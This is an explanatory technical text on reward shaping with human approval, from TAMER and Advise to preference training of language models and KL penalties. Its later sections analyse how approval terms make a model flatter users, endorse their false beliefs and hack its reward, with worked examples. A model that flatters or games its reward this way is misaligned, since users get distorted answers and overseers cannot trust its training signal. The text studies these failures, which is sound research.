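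Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the scores, since adding the same amount to every moment doesn't change which of two equally long clips is preferred. Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores to an average of zero, which removes general generosity. This shift can't be enough by itself, as the dog teachers' average of −0.03 showed. But they also hid the ends of games from the agent, so it experienced one continuous game with no ending to avoid and lost nothing by making progress. This is the second remedy of Knox and Stone.

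Finally, the contractors kept labelling while the agent learned. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start, using simulated labels, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Fresh labels can teach the reward model that such a loop is worth little. The dog teachers also saw their learners go round in circles, but they graded one step at a time, and each step along the path was good. Christiano and colleagues did not test these differences separately with human labels in Enduro, so nobody knows which mattered most.

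The method also does not tie the agent to the game's own goal. In another run, the researchers labelled the clips themselves and preferred those in which the car kept level with other cars. After about 1,300 comparisons, the agent drove alongside other cars for much of the race, as the researchers wanted, although that is not how to win at Enduro.

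## Eight ways of combining a trainer's approval with the task reward

The maze trainers, dog teachers and Atari labellers supplied their agents' only reward. Many tasks also have their own reward, such as a game's score or a program's count of the steps a car needs to get up a hill. The designer then has to decide where to use the approval. Most researchers suggested adding it to the reward, but it can instead change the agent's estimates of how good each action is, or its rule for choosing among actions. Knox and Stone compared eight arrangements on one task in 2010, and the two that did best over a whole run did not change the reward.

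### TAMER, a model of the trainer

All eight arrangements start from TAMER, the method that learned from key presses in the maze and mountain-car experiments. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes it in full. Its model, H(s, a), predicts the approval for action a in state s, and every key press is a training example. If the model predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the program raises the prediction by a fraction of the difference. If the trainer presses nothing, the program leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

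The program can ignore future approval because the trainer has already thought ahead. Someone who punishes a car for rolling the wrong way is thinking about the next few seconds, so the punishment already reflects the action's long-run effects. The program still has to match the trainer's feedback to the right actions. In mountain car the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so the program spreads the credit for each piece of feedback evenly over whatever the car did between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

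Agents trained this way learn quickly and then stop improving. With nine human trainers, Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. The strongest automatic method in Knox and Stone's comparison had learned nothing after 500 games, but after 3,000 it cleared 586,103 lines. In mountain car, the human-trained agents beat a well-tuned automatic learner for the first five episodes, and then the two performed about equally.

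Knox and Stone concluded that the two signals complement each other. They call the task reward "poor yet flawless". In chess it might be 1 for a win and 0 for every earlier move, which gives the learner little feedback during the game, but it is flawless because it defines the goal. Approval is rich yet flawed. A trainer can comment on any move, but trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

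### Eight combinations in mountain car

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) compares the methods by combining finished models of H with SARSA, an algorithm similar to Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next. In the table, w is a weight that shrinks and c is a constant weight. Some of the names come from the paper and others are descriptive.

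| Method | What the program does | Where H enters | Does its influence fade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading bonus | Adds w × H to the task reward | Reward | Yes, w falls by 2% after each episode |
| Extra input | Gives H to the value estimator as one more feature | Value estimates | Only if the agent learns to ignore it |
| Starting estimates | Trains Q to match c × H before learning begins | Value estimates | Yes, as experience corrects them |
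| Q augmentation | Uses Q + c × H wherever the learner would use Q | Value estimates and choice of action | c stays constant |
| Extra action | Adds the option "do what TAMER would do" | Available actions | No schedule |
| Action biasing | Picks the action with the highest Q + w × H | Choice of action only | Yes, w falls by 2% after each episode |
| Control sharing | Lets TAMER pick the action with probability p | Choice of action only | Yes, p starts at 1 and falls by 2% after each episode |
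| Potential from approval | Takes the highest H in each state as its potential and pays c × the change | Reward | c stays constant |

Knox and Stone wanted the influence of H to recede, so that the optimal policies would stay the same. Q augmentation seems to break this rule, but in a table of Q-values it does no lasting harm. The learner works out its error from Q + c × H and corrects Q by some fraction of it. Since c × H never changes, the sum moves by exactly the same amount. The sum therefore learns just as an ordinary table would if its estimates had started c × H higher, which is Wiewiora's head start again. (Mountain car has continuous positions and speeds, so there is no such table and the match is only rough.)

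The task reward was −1 for every step until the car reached the top. Knox and Stone used two models of H, one from the best of 19 trainers and one from a trainer ranked near the middle. They tested each combination with several weights, in at least 30 runs of 500 episodes, and report results for the best weight. They counted a method as successful if it beat both plain SARSA and plain TAMER, either over the whole run or the last 100 episodes.

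Action biasing collected the most reward over the whole run with both trainers' models, followed by control sharing. These two and the fading bonus were the only methods that beat plain SARSA over the whole run whether the learner's estimates started high or low. Q augmentation beat plain SARSA only when the estimates started low. The extra input did worse than plain SARSA throughout. The extra action helped with the best trainer's model but did badly with the typical trainer's. When Knox and Stone gave plain SARSA 1,000 episodes instead of 500, it still fell short of almost all the combinations that had beaten it.

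A weight that falls by 2% per episode is down to about 0.03% of its starting value by episode 400. The fading bonus had practically vanished by the last 100 episodes, so the good driving in those episodes shows how the agents drove under the task reward alone, but doesn't show that the bonus was harmless while it was large.

Most of the combinations worked better when the value estimates started low, whereas plain SARSA did better when they started at 0. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, 0 is higher than any true value, so the estimates can only fall. Each time the trainer's model steers the agent to a good action, that action starts to look worse than the ones the agent hasn't tried. If the estimates instead start at about −120, roughly the return of a decent policy from a bad position, the good action starts to look better than the untried ones.

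The potential derived from approval had the least influence of the eight methods. Knox and Stone suggest that approval ranks the actions within a state but gives little information about which states are valuable. In the three-cell example, a trainer who gives 3 for every step forward and nothing for a step back has a highest approval of 3 in all three cells. The potential is therefore flat, and the shaping term is zero for any move between cells. Taking the maximum discarded the difference between forward and back, which held all the information. Potentials based on distance to the goal had worked well in the 1999 experiments, so the problem was deriving one from approval. Knox and Stone add that their trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about how good a state is. Their formula also omits the discount factor, so it loses the theorem's guarantee at any γ below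 1.

### Guiding the choice of action

Two years later, in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) tested the four most successful methods on a second task, cart pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The task reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up. Action biasing and control sharing beat both plain SARSA and plain TAMER on both tasks, both over whole runs and at the end of them. Q augmentation also beat plain SARSA and plain TAMER on cart pole, but by a significantly smaller margin. The reward bonus made no significant difference on cart pole even at its best weight.

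Knox and Stone found the same order when they compared how sensitive each method was to its weight, which matters when there isn't time to test many settings. They concluded that a method did better the more directly it affected the choice of action, and worse the more it affected the update of the value estimates. Q augmentation affects both, and its results fell in between. The evidence for this general rule is limited, because it comes from two tasks and one of the researchers trained the cart-pole model, but the reasoning behind the rule is easy to check.

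With γ = 0.9 and the task reward alone, a step forward from cell 2 is worth 9 and a step back is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.3. Adding approval of 3 for each forward step to the reward made pacing (15.8) better than finishing (14.7). If the approval only biases the choice, the agent in cell 2 compares 9 + 3 = 12 with 7.3 and steps forward, and it does the same in cell 3. H then provides, in Knox and Stone's phrase, "guidance but not an objective". The 3 affects only the choice of step and isn't added to the total that the agent is trying to increase, so the agent gains nothing by going back to collect it again, even with a higher discount factor.

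A bias can still do damage if the trainer is wrong. Suppose the trainer gives stepping back an approval of 3. In cell 2 the agent now compares 7.3 + 3 = 10.3 with 9, and turns back. Under Q-learning, its value estimates stay correct as long as it occasionally tries the other action. Once the weight on the trainer's opinion falls below 0.57, the estimates outweigh the bias and the agent goes to the goal. If the weight decays by 2% per episode, this takes 28 episodes. If the weight stayed at 1, the agent would keep turning back forever, even with perfect estimates. SARSA values the agent's actual behaviour, including the bias, so its estimates become correct only as the bias shrinks.

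A bonus in the reward can fade on the same schedule, and the original optimal policy then becomes optimal again. How long this takes depends on γ. For the forward-step approval of 3, pacing stops being the best policy after 6 episodes at γ = 0.9, but only after 133 at γ = 0.99. By then the agent has learned value estimates that include the bonus, and it has to unlearn them. The weight also drops only when an episode ends, so if an agent paces forever, its bonus doesn't fade unless the programmer has set a time limit.

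Both schedules assume that the trainer has finished before the agent starts to learn from the task reward. Knox and Stone also built a version in which the trainer can step in at any time. For each region of states and actions, the program keeps a number that tracks how recently the trainer taught there. Feedback raises the number for regions near the current state, up to a maximum of 1, and without feedback it decays. The weight on H is a constant multiplied by the average of the nearby numbers. The trainer's model therefore has 18 times as much influence where that average is 0.9 as where it is 0.05, and if the trainer stops for good, the influence fades everywhere. Agents trained this way did better than plain SARSA on both tasks, but each condition had only three runs, too few for a significance test, and the trainer was one of the researchers.

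### Approval as evidence about the right action

Action biasing still treats approval as a quantity, so someone has to decide how many points a key press is worth. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, an algorithm that doesn't convert approval into points. It treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is best, and combines that evidence with what the agent has learned from the task reward. The action-signalling learner of Ho and colleagues later treated feedback in much the same way.

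The program counts, for each action in each state, how many more times the teacher has said "right" than "wrong". Call this difference Δ. It also needs an estimate of the teacher's consistency C, the probability that a given label is correct. The probability that the action is a good one is then

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8, two give 0.94 and three give 0.985. If C is 0.5, the labels are random, and the formula returns 0.5 for any number of them. The program multiplies the probabilities from the feedback by the agent's own. Suppose the agent's experience gives forward a probability of 0.4 of being the best action in cell 2, and back 0.6. If exactly one of the two is best, a single "right" for forward gives forward 0.8 and back 0.2. The products are 0.32 and 0.12, so the agent goes forward with probability 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 0.73.

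Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger against action biasing, control sharing and a reward bonus. The teacher was a program that knew the best move in every state, which let them vary how often it gave feedback and how often the feedback was wrong. They used four settings of feedback frequency and error rate in each game. Advise learned fastest in six of the eight tests and action biasing in the other two, while control sharing did worse than no teacher in three. When every move received a correct label, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man on a scale where 0 means no better than learning without a teacher, compared with 0.58 for action biasing and 0.54 for the reward bonus.

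The comparison somewhat favoured Advise. Griffith and colleagues gave it the true value of C each time, which nobody knows in advance with real people, but kept the other methods at settings they had tuned for perfect feedback.

The labels never enter the reward, so they cannot create a positive circuit. But the method relies on the teacher being right more often than wrong about each action. If there are two actions, and a teacher with an assumed C of 0.8 labels the wrong one "right" five times and never labels the other, the feedback gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of the wrong action. The agent's own experience has to outweigh those odds before it acts correctly, and unlike the fading weights, the odds don't shrink with time. The dog teachers who rewarded steps the wrong way along the path made this kind of mistake.

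### Turning advice into a potential

A fading weight protects the goal by eventually discarding the trainer's advice. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) wanted to keep advice of any form in the reward permanently and still have the guarantee of the 1999 theorem.

People find it natural to give advice such as "do this here", but awkward to express it as a potential. Suppose an expert wants to encourage action a in state s, so she gives that pair a potential of 1 and every other pair a potential of 0. Ignoring discounting, an agent that takes the recommended action moves from a potential of 1 to 0 and receives an added reward of −1, which punishes the behaviour she meant to encourage. To avoid this, she would have to set potentials for everything that can follow, which requires knowing how the environment works.

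Harutyunyan and colleagues had the program find those potentials. Write B(s, a) for the advice, for example 3 for each forward step. Alongside its ordinary Q-values, the agent learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), using −B as the reward. Once these have settled, and leaving chance aside, they satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Rearranged, this becomes

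γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = B(s, a)

The left-hand side is a shaping term in potential form, and it equals the advice exactly. Because Φ depends on the action, an agent would normally have to add it back when choosing what to do. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that adding back the starting value of Φ was enough, so nothing had to be added if Φ started at zero.

The first results looked good. On a grid of 20 by 20 cells with the goal in the far corner, the advice was a reward of 1 for any step right or down. Agents that received this reward directly got worse over time, as they discovered a loop that kept earning it. Agents given the converted advice learned faster than agents given none. On cart pole, where a perfect run lasted 10,000 steps, agents averaged 9,982 steps in the last tenth of training with the converted advice, 9,511 with the same advice added directly, and 5,115 with no advice.

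The two properties can't both hold. If the shaping term equals B exactly, the agent receives the same rewards as it would if B were added directly, including in loops. In the three-cell example, Φ for an agent that finishes from cell 2 is −(3 + 0.9 × 3) = −5.7. The shaped value is the task value minus the potential, or 9 + 5.7 = 14.7. For an agent that paces, it is 0 + 15.8 = 15.8. These values are the same as when approval is added directly to the reward, so pacing still has the higher value.

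In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found the mistake in the proof. The agent has to add back the current value of Φ at every step, because the starting value is correct only for the first step. The earlier tests had used only good advice, so the researchers built a two-by-two grid with an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents that added back the current Φ settled on the shortest route, while agents using the 2015 method never did, even with much more exploration.

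With the correction, agents that received good expert advice learned more slowly than agents with no expert, which surprised Behboudian and colleagues. Positive advice lowers Φ as the agent learns. Earlier, less negative values of Φ have already shaped the Q-values through the reward. The agent then adds the latest, more negative value, which leaves a net penalty on the actions the expert recommended.

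They therefore took the advice out of the reward again. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone and chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where ξ starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to 0. (The minus sign is there because Φ adds up negated advice.) Once ξ reaches 0, only the task reward matters. PIES found the shortest route on the small grid even with the bad expert, and with good advice it learned faster than plain SARSA on the 20-by-20 grid and on cart pole.

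PIES is close to action biasing, except that TAMER's model predicts approval only for the next action, while Φ also adds up the advice that will follow. Behboudian and colleagues count this as an advantage because the agent takes account of where the advice is leading. But the same kind of sum made pacing attractive in the three cells, so while ξ is high the agent may be drawn into a loop that would not attract it under a one-step model.

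The guarantee also doesn't specify how fast to fade the advice. On the small grid, the best settings Behboudian and colleagues found were 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the advice is good, and a designer who knew it was bad wouldn't use it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods whose extra signal changes during training, and lists as an open question how the speed of change relates to the learner's stability.

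### Keeping the bonus without changing the ranking

Some tasks are so hard to explore that the agent performs much worse once the extra reward is removed. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent seldom scores unless something else encourages it to explore. Their bonus rewarded reaching unfamiliar situations and did not come from people, but the problem of protecting the task reward is the same. They faded the bonus to zero by the middle of training, as in PIES. The agents did well at first, got rapidly worse as the bonus ran out, and never recovered.

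Methods in potential form did no better in this game. One of them gives the agent bonuses throughout the episode and deducts them all at the last step. The deduction comes late, so it has to be larger to make up for discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step requires a deduction of about 23,000 a thousand steps later. Agents trained with this method never scored a point.

ADOPS, Forbes and colleagues' own method, corrects the bonus only where it would change which actions look better than the agent's current policy. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus. If an action is worse than the current policy by the task reward but better once the bonus is included, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is slightly worse again. If an action is at least as good by the task reward but the bonus makes it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus.

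Suppose an agent in cell 3 currently finishes every time, with the usual approval of 3 per forward step. Entering the goal is worth 10 in task reward and 3 in approval, or 13 in all. Turning back and then finishing is worth 8.1 in task reward and 0.9 × 5.7 = 5.13 in approval, or 13.23 in all. Approval therefore makes the worse action worth 0.23 more. ADOPS deducts slightly more than 0.23 from the approval for stepping back and leaves the 3 for stepping forward unchanged, so finishing is still best. The agent's total approval now depends on what it does, which is impossible with a potential.

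The program has to know which action the task reward favours, but people add approval because the agent doesn't know that yet. The proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would be strictly better. Early in training the estimates are poor, so Forbes and colleagues' most successful version starts with the uncorrected bonus and phases the correction in. Over 20 runs it scored significantly higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038), and all versions of ADOPS beat the method that faded the bonus to zero. A trainer's approval would be a harder test than a novelty bonus, because the estimates of future approval would have to adjust as the trainer's standards rise with the agent's performance.

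## Why approval of a whole answer is rarely neutral

The dog teachers and the mountain-car trainers could react to every step. With language models, the preference model usually scores an answer only when it is complete, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. For that score, the episode has one step, with the prompt as the starting state and the complete answer as the action. An agent can't repeat a circuit in a single step, so the positive circuits of the earlier cases disappear. But hardly any bonus now has the potential form.

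### One step leaves only a constant

Write x for the prompt and y for the answer. In the potential form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), s is now the prompt and s′ is the end of the episode, where the potential has to be zero. So

F(x, y) = γ × 0 − Φ(x) = −Φ(x)

and y has dropped out. The bonus can differ from one prompt to the next, but every answer to the same prompt gets the same amount. A bonus that favours a polite answer over a curt one can't take this form. Like any bonus outside the potential form, it would overturn some task reward, here one that slightly favours the curt answer.

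Dividing the answer into tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time, doesn't change this. Each unfinished answer is then a state with its own potential, and the shaping rewards can vary from token to token. They still telescope, so their discounted total is −Φ(x) whatever the answer is. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes shaping of this kind, using a potential taken from a model of answer length. The language model gets feedback at each token, but the shaping does not directly reward it for producing a short answer.

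If a designer gave the finished answer its own potential, Φ(x, y), the total would include a term that the designer could set to produce any score. Any bonus would then fit the formula, even one that rewards only flattery, so fitting the formula would no longer guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps non-zero potentials at the end, despite the risk that Grześ described, to give an agent a lasting incentive to explore.

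### What comparisons leave open

Preference models for whole answers usually rest on an assumption called the Bradley-Terry model: the probability that a person chooses y₁ over y₂ depends on the difference between their scores r:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

As with the Atari clips, adding the same amount to every score changes none of these probabilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt:

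r(x, y) − r′(x, y) = f(x)

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" calls two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt x and not on the answer. It shows that equivalent rewards predict the same human choices and lead to the same optimal policy in ordinary preference training. The amount f(x) is the same as the shaping term −Φ(x) when the whole answer is treated as one step.

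Rafailov and colleagues' training method relies on the freedom to choose among equivalent rewards. Each class of equivalent rewards contains one that can be written in terms of the language model's probabilities, so they can train the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model.

Comparisons show how the answers to a prompt differ in score, but not the part of the score that is neutral. Adding approval to a task reward can therefore move the optimum, because the differences in score can change which answer is best.

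The neutral part can still help training. Some earlier systems subtracted the score of a human-written answer to the same prompt. This leaves the optimum unchanged but, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, makes the learning updates less noisy. It is shaping in the original sense because it affects only how easily the model learns.

### When the best answer stays best

An approval term that isn't neutral in general can still leave the best answer in place for a particular prompt. Let R be the task reward, A the approval score (not the advantage, which used the same letter earlier) and λ (lambda) the weight on approval, so that the model trains on R + λA. If y* is the answer with the highest task reward, it stays ahead of a rival y as long as

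λ × [A(y) − A(y*)] < R(y*) − R(y)

The bracket on the left is how much less approval the best answer, y*, gets than another answer, and the right-hand side is how much more task reward it gets. The condition must hold for every other answer. It always holds for answers that get less approval than y*.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a short story with a weak ending. A candid answer has a task reward of 1.0 and an approval score of 0.2, while a flattering one has a task reward of 0.6 and an approval score of 0.9. The candid answer is 0.4 higher on task reward and 0.7 lower on approval, so it has the higher total until λ, the weight on approval, reaches 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. At λ = 0.5, the candid answer totals 1.10 and the flattering one 1.05. At λ = 0.6, the totals are 1.12 and 1.14, so a model that maximises the total always gives the flattering answer.

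A third answer might mention the weak ending but play it down, with a task reward of 0.95 and an approval score of 0.5. Its task reward is only 0.05 lower than the candid answer's, and its approval is 0.3 higher, so it overtakes the candid answer when λ passes about 0.17. A language model can write many answers, and some will be nearly as good as the best one and slightly more pleasing, so in practice the λ at which approval changes which answer scores highest is likely to be very low.

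Flipping a near-tie does little harm, though. Another answer can win only if its shortfall in task reward is no larger than λ times its advantage in approval. If approval scores run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.3, the winning answer's task reward is at most 0.3 below that of the best answer. This bound is only useful if approval scores have a limited range. Comparisons don't limit the range, because a larger gap between a preference model's scores can always represent a stronger preference.

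If two answers have exactly the same task reward, any positive λ gives the one with higher approval a higher total reward. Strictly speaking, this breaks policy invariance, because one of the optimal policies is no longer optimal, but it doesn't reduce task reward.

### The KL penalty removes the threshold

So far the model has put all its probability on the answer with the highest total. Most preference training doesn't allow that. It includes a KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from a reference model, which is usually the same language model before this stage of training. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the preference model is accurate, and it preserves variety. The training objective for each prompt is

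average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the answers that π gives.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 and setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

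r(y) − β × [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] + constant = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(reward / β) and then normalized. The odds between any two answers are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(difference in reward / β).

In the story example, suppose the reference model gives the candid and flattering answers equally often, and β = 0.2. Under the task reward alone, the odds of a candid answer are e^(0.4/0.2) = 7.4 to 1, so the model is candid 88% of the time. The KL penalty isn't neutral either, since without it the model would always be candid. At λ = 0.3, the total reward is 1.06 for the candid answer and 0.87 for the flattering one. The candid answer still has the higher total, but its odds fall to e^(0.19/0.2) = 2.6 to 1, so the model is candid only 72% of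 the time.

| Weight λ | Candid total | Flattering total | Candid share without KL penalty | Candid share with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.69 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.87 | 100% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 100% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.14 | 0% | 48% |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 0% | 18% |

Even a tiny approval weight λ slightly lowers the candid share in the last column, because approval multiplies the odds of a candid answer by e^(−λ × deficit / β), which is below 1 for any positive λ. A designer who checks only which answer scores highest would see no change until λ = 0.57, by which point the candid share has fallen from 88% to 50%.

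Weakening the penalty nearly restores the threshold. At β = 0.05 and λ = 0.3, the model is candid 98% of the time. But a weaker penalty also lets the model move further from the reference, where the preference model's scores are less reliable.

An added reward leaves the KL-penalised optimum unchanged if and only if it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy π gives r(x, y) = β log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt x, so two rewards with the same optimum can differ only by such a term.

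### How often approval favours the wrong answer

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same formula to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. Divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user (share p₁ before training) and those that correct the user (share p₀). Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(r/β) within each group, and Z the average over all answers. Training then raises the share of agreeing answers by

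p₁ × p₀ × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The same formula applies to the story example. We start from the model trained on the task reward alone, which flatters 12% of the time and is candid 88%, and train it further on 0.3 × A. The flattering answer has a weight of e^(0.27/0.2) = 3.86, the candid one e^(0.06/0.2) = 1.35, and the average weight is 1.65. The formula gives an increase of 0.12 × 0.88 × 2.51 / 1.65 = 0.16, so flattery rises from 12% to 28%, as in the table.

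The product p₁ × p₀ is small when the model is nearly certain of its answer, so approval has the most influence on prompts where the model is undecided. If the model had been candid 99% of the time, the same approval would have reduced that only to about 97%.

Average scores can also mislead. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 2. The agreeing answers average only 0.2, and at β = 1 training makes them less common, since m₁ is 1.6 and m₀ is 2.7. At β = 0.2, the rare high score raises m₁ to about 2,200, while m₀ is 148, so training makes agreement more common. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap in average scores reliably predicts the direction of this change only when the reward has a weak influence.

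They also measured the gap in public preference models. For each factual question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses had the higher average score for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where endorsing responses scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

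Because Shapira and colleagues instructed the model to either agree with the user or correct them, the 30 to 40% figure reflects what the preference models reward, not how often users encounter sycophancy. Still, it shows that a true answer often receives less approval than one that agrees with the user.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the story example, their formula deducts 0.21 from the flattering answer (λ times the approval deficit, or 0.3 × 0.7), which brings the model back to 88%. The deduction requires a program that can detect agreement with a false belief, and they warn that a model trained against such a program may learn to exploit its errors.

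### Which changes of reward preserve what

The two conditions, a margin without the KL penalty and a constant with it, are special cases of more general theorems. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much a reward function can change without changing a given object computed from it.

For the set of optimal policies, their condition is that each state s can be given a number Ψ(s) such that, on average over chance outcomes, every action satisfies

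new reward + γΨ(s′) ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. Ψ serves as the new value function. This allows much more than potential-based shaping does, but only for a given environment and discount factor. The approval of 2 per forward step in the three cells meets the condition at γ = 0.9 and fails it at γ = 0.99. When the episode is a single answer, the condition becomes R + λA ≤ Ψ(x), with equality only for the answers that were best before, and that is the margin condition again.

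They found a stricter rule for policies that choose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with value. The only reward changes that preserve such a policy are potential-based shaping and shifting reward between an action's chance outcomes without changing its average. Even doubling every reward changes the policy. In the story example, doubling would leave the candid answer the most likely but raise its probability under the task reward from 88% to 98%. One of the policies they studied maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. A KL penalty is equivalent to that bonus plus a fixed reward of β log π_ref for each answer, so the rule also applies to preference training.

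| What has to stay the same | Changes allowed in general | Changes allowed for one whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| The set of optimal policies | Any that keep the same actions optimal in every state | Any that keep the same answers on top |
| The optimum with a KL penalty | Potential-based shaping; moving reward between chance outcomes | A constant for each prompt |

People's mistakes can reveal how much better one answer is than another. If someone always picked the better of two answers, their choices would reveal only a ranking. If they pick the better answer 55% of the time in one pair and 99% in another, their choices also reveal the size of the gaps, which the margin condition requires. But the theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and errors that follow a given formula exactly, and people's actual errors may not follow any such formula. All these results are also limited to environments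 with a finite number of states and actions.

### Why an unhackable approval term adds nothing

A designer might also want a guarantee that covers the whole course of training, not only its end point. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a pair of reward functions as *hackable* if one policy is better than another by the first reward and worse by the second. If no such pair of policies exists, raising one reward can never lower the other, whatever path training takes.

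"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that two reward functions are almost never unhackable, meaning that a change of policy that scores higher on one never scores lower on the other. If policies may act at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them values all policies equally. The result still holds when only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

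Adding approval can change which of two models scores higher, even when the total reward ranks individual answers in the same order as the task reward. Suppose the story example also has an evasive answer, with a task reward of 0 and an approval score of 0.5. At λ = 0.3 the totals are 1.06 for the candid answer, 0.87 for the flattering one and 0.15 for the evasive one, the same order as under the task reward. A model that is candid 70% of the time and evasive otherwise has a higher average task reward than one that always flatters, 0.70 against 0.60, but a lower average total, 0.79 against 0.87. Training that moves from the first model to the second therefore raises the total and lowers the task reward.

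R and R + λA rank all such mixtures identically only if λA is a multiple of R plus a constant for each prompt. In that case, approval adds nothing new to the task reward. Any other approval term makes the pair hackable.

The theorem has several exceptions. When the list of policies is finite, there are always pairs of different rewards that are unhackable. Skalse, Howe and colleagues give the example of a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a simple reward of 1 for each room cleaned is safe. If the third room is worth 3 instead, cleaning only that room earns less than cleaning the other two under the simple reward, but more under the true reward. In the story example, λ = 0.3 would be safe if the model had to pick one of the three answers and give it every time.

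They also concede that their definition may be too strict. A hackable pair of reward functions need not lead to hacking, since training may never reach the policies that the two rank differently. They suggest ignoring disagreements that reduce the true reward by less than some small amount, and recommend limiting how strongly training optimises.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more lenient test. When a substitute reward correlates with the true one under a reference policy, the test counts the result of training on it as reward hacking only if the trained policy earns less true reward than the reference. At β = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, the story model passes because its average task reward is 0.89, above the reference model's 0.80. It would have reached 0.95 without approval, but the test doesn't measure that loss. A designer who wants to know whether approval moved the optimum has to compare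 the model with one trained on the task reward alone.

### A learned bonus that cites the theorem

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, July 2026) presents MeRLa, a bonus for preference training that is supposed to leave the optimal policy unchanged because it has the potential form. A small neural network takes numerical summaries of the prompt and the complete answer and outputs a single score. Training maximises the preference model's score plus 0.3 times this bonus.

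Chu writes the bonus as a sum of changes in potential from token to token and trains the network with a penalty for departing from that form. In a proof sketch, Chu notes that the sum depends only on the first and last states, and concludes that it doesn't depend on the policy. But the policy chooses the last state, which is the finished answer, and the paper never sets that state's potential to zero, so the sum can still depend on the policy.

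The penalty can't fix this, because any bonus fits the formula when finished answers can have their own potentials. Even a penalty of zero would not guarantee that the bonus is neutral. Chu reports a final penalty of 0.0034 as evidence that the bonus is nearly neutral, and concedes that the guarantee is exact only when the penalty is zero.

Another part of the training objective pushes the bonus away from neutrality by rewarding the network for helping to separate answers people preferred from answers they rejected. A score that is the same for every answer to a prompt cancels out of that comparison, so the network can do better on this part only by scoring answers to the same prompt differently.

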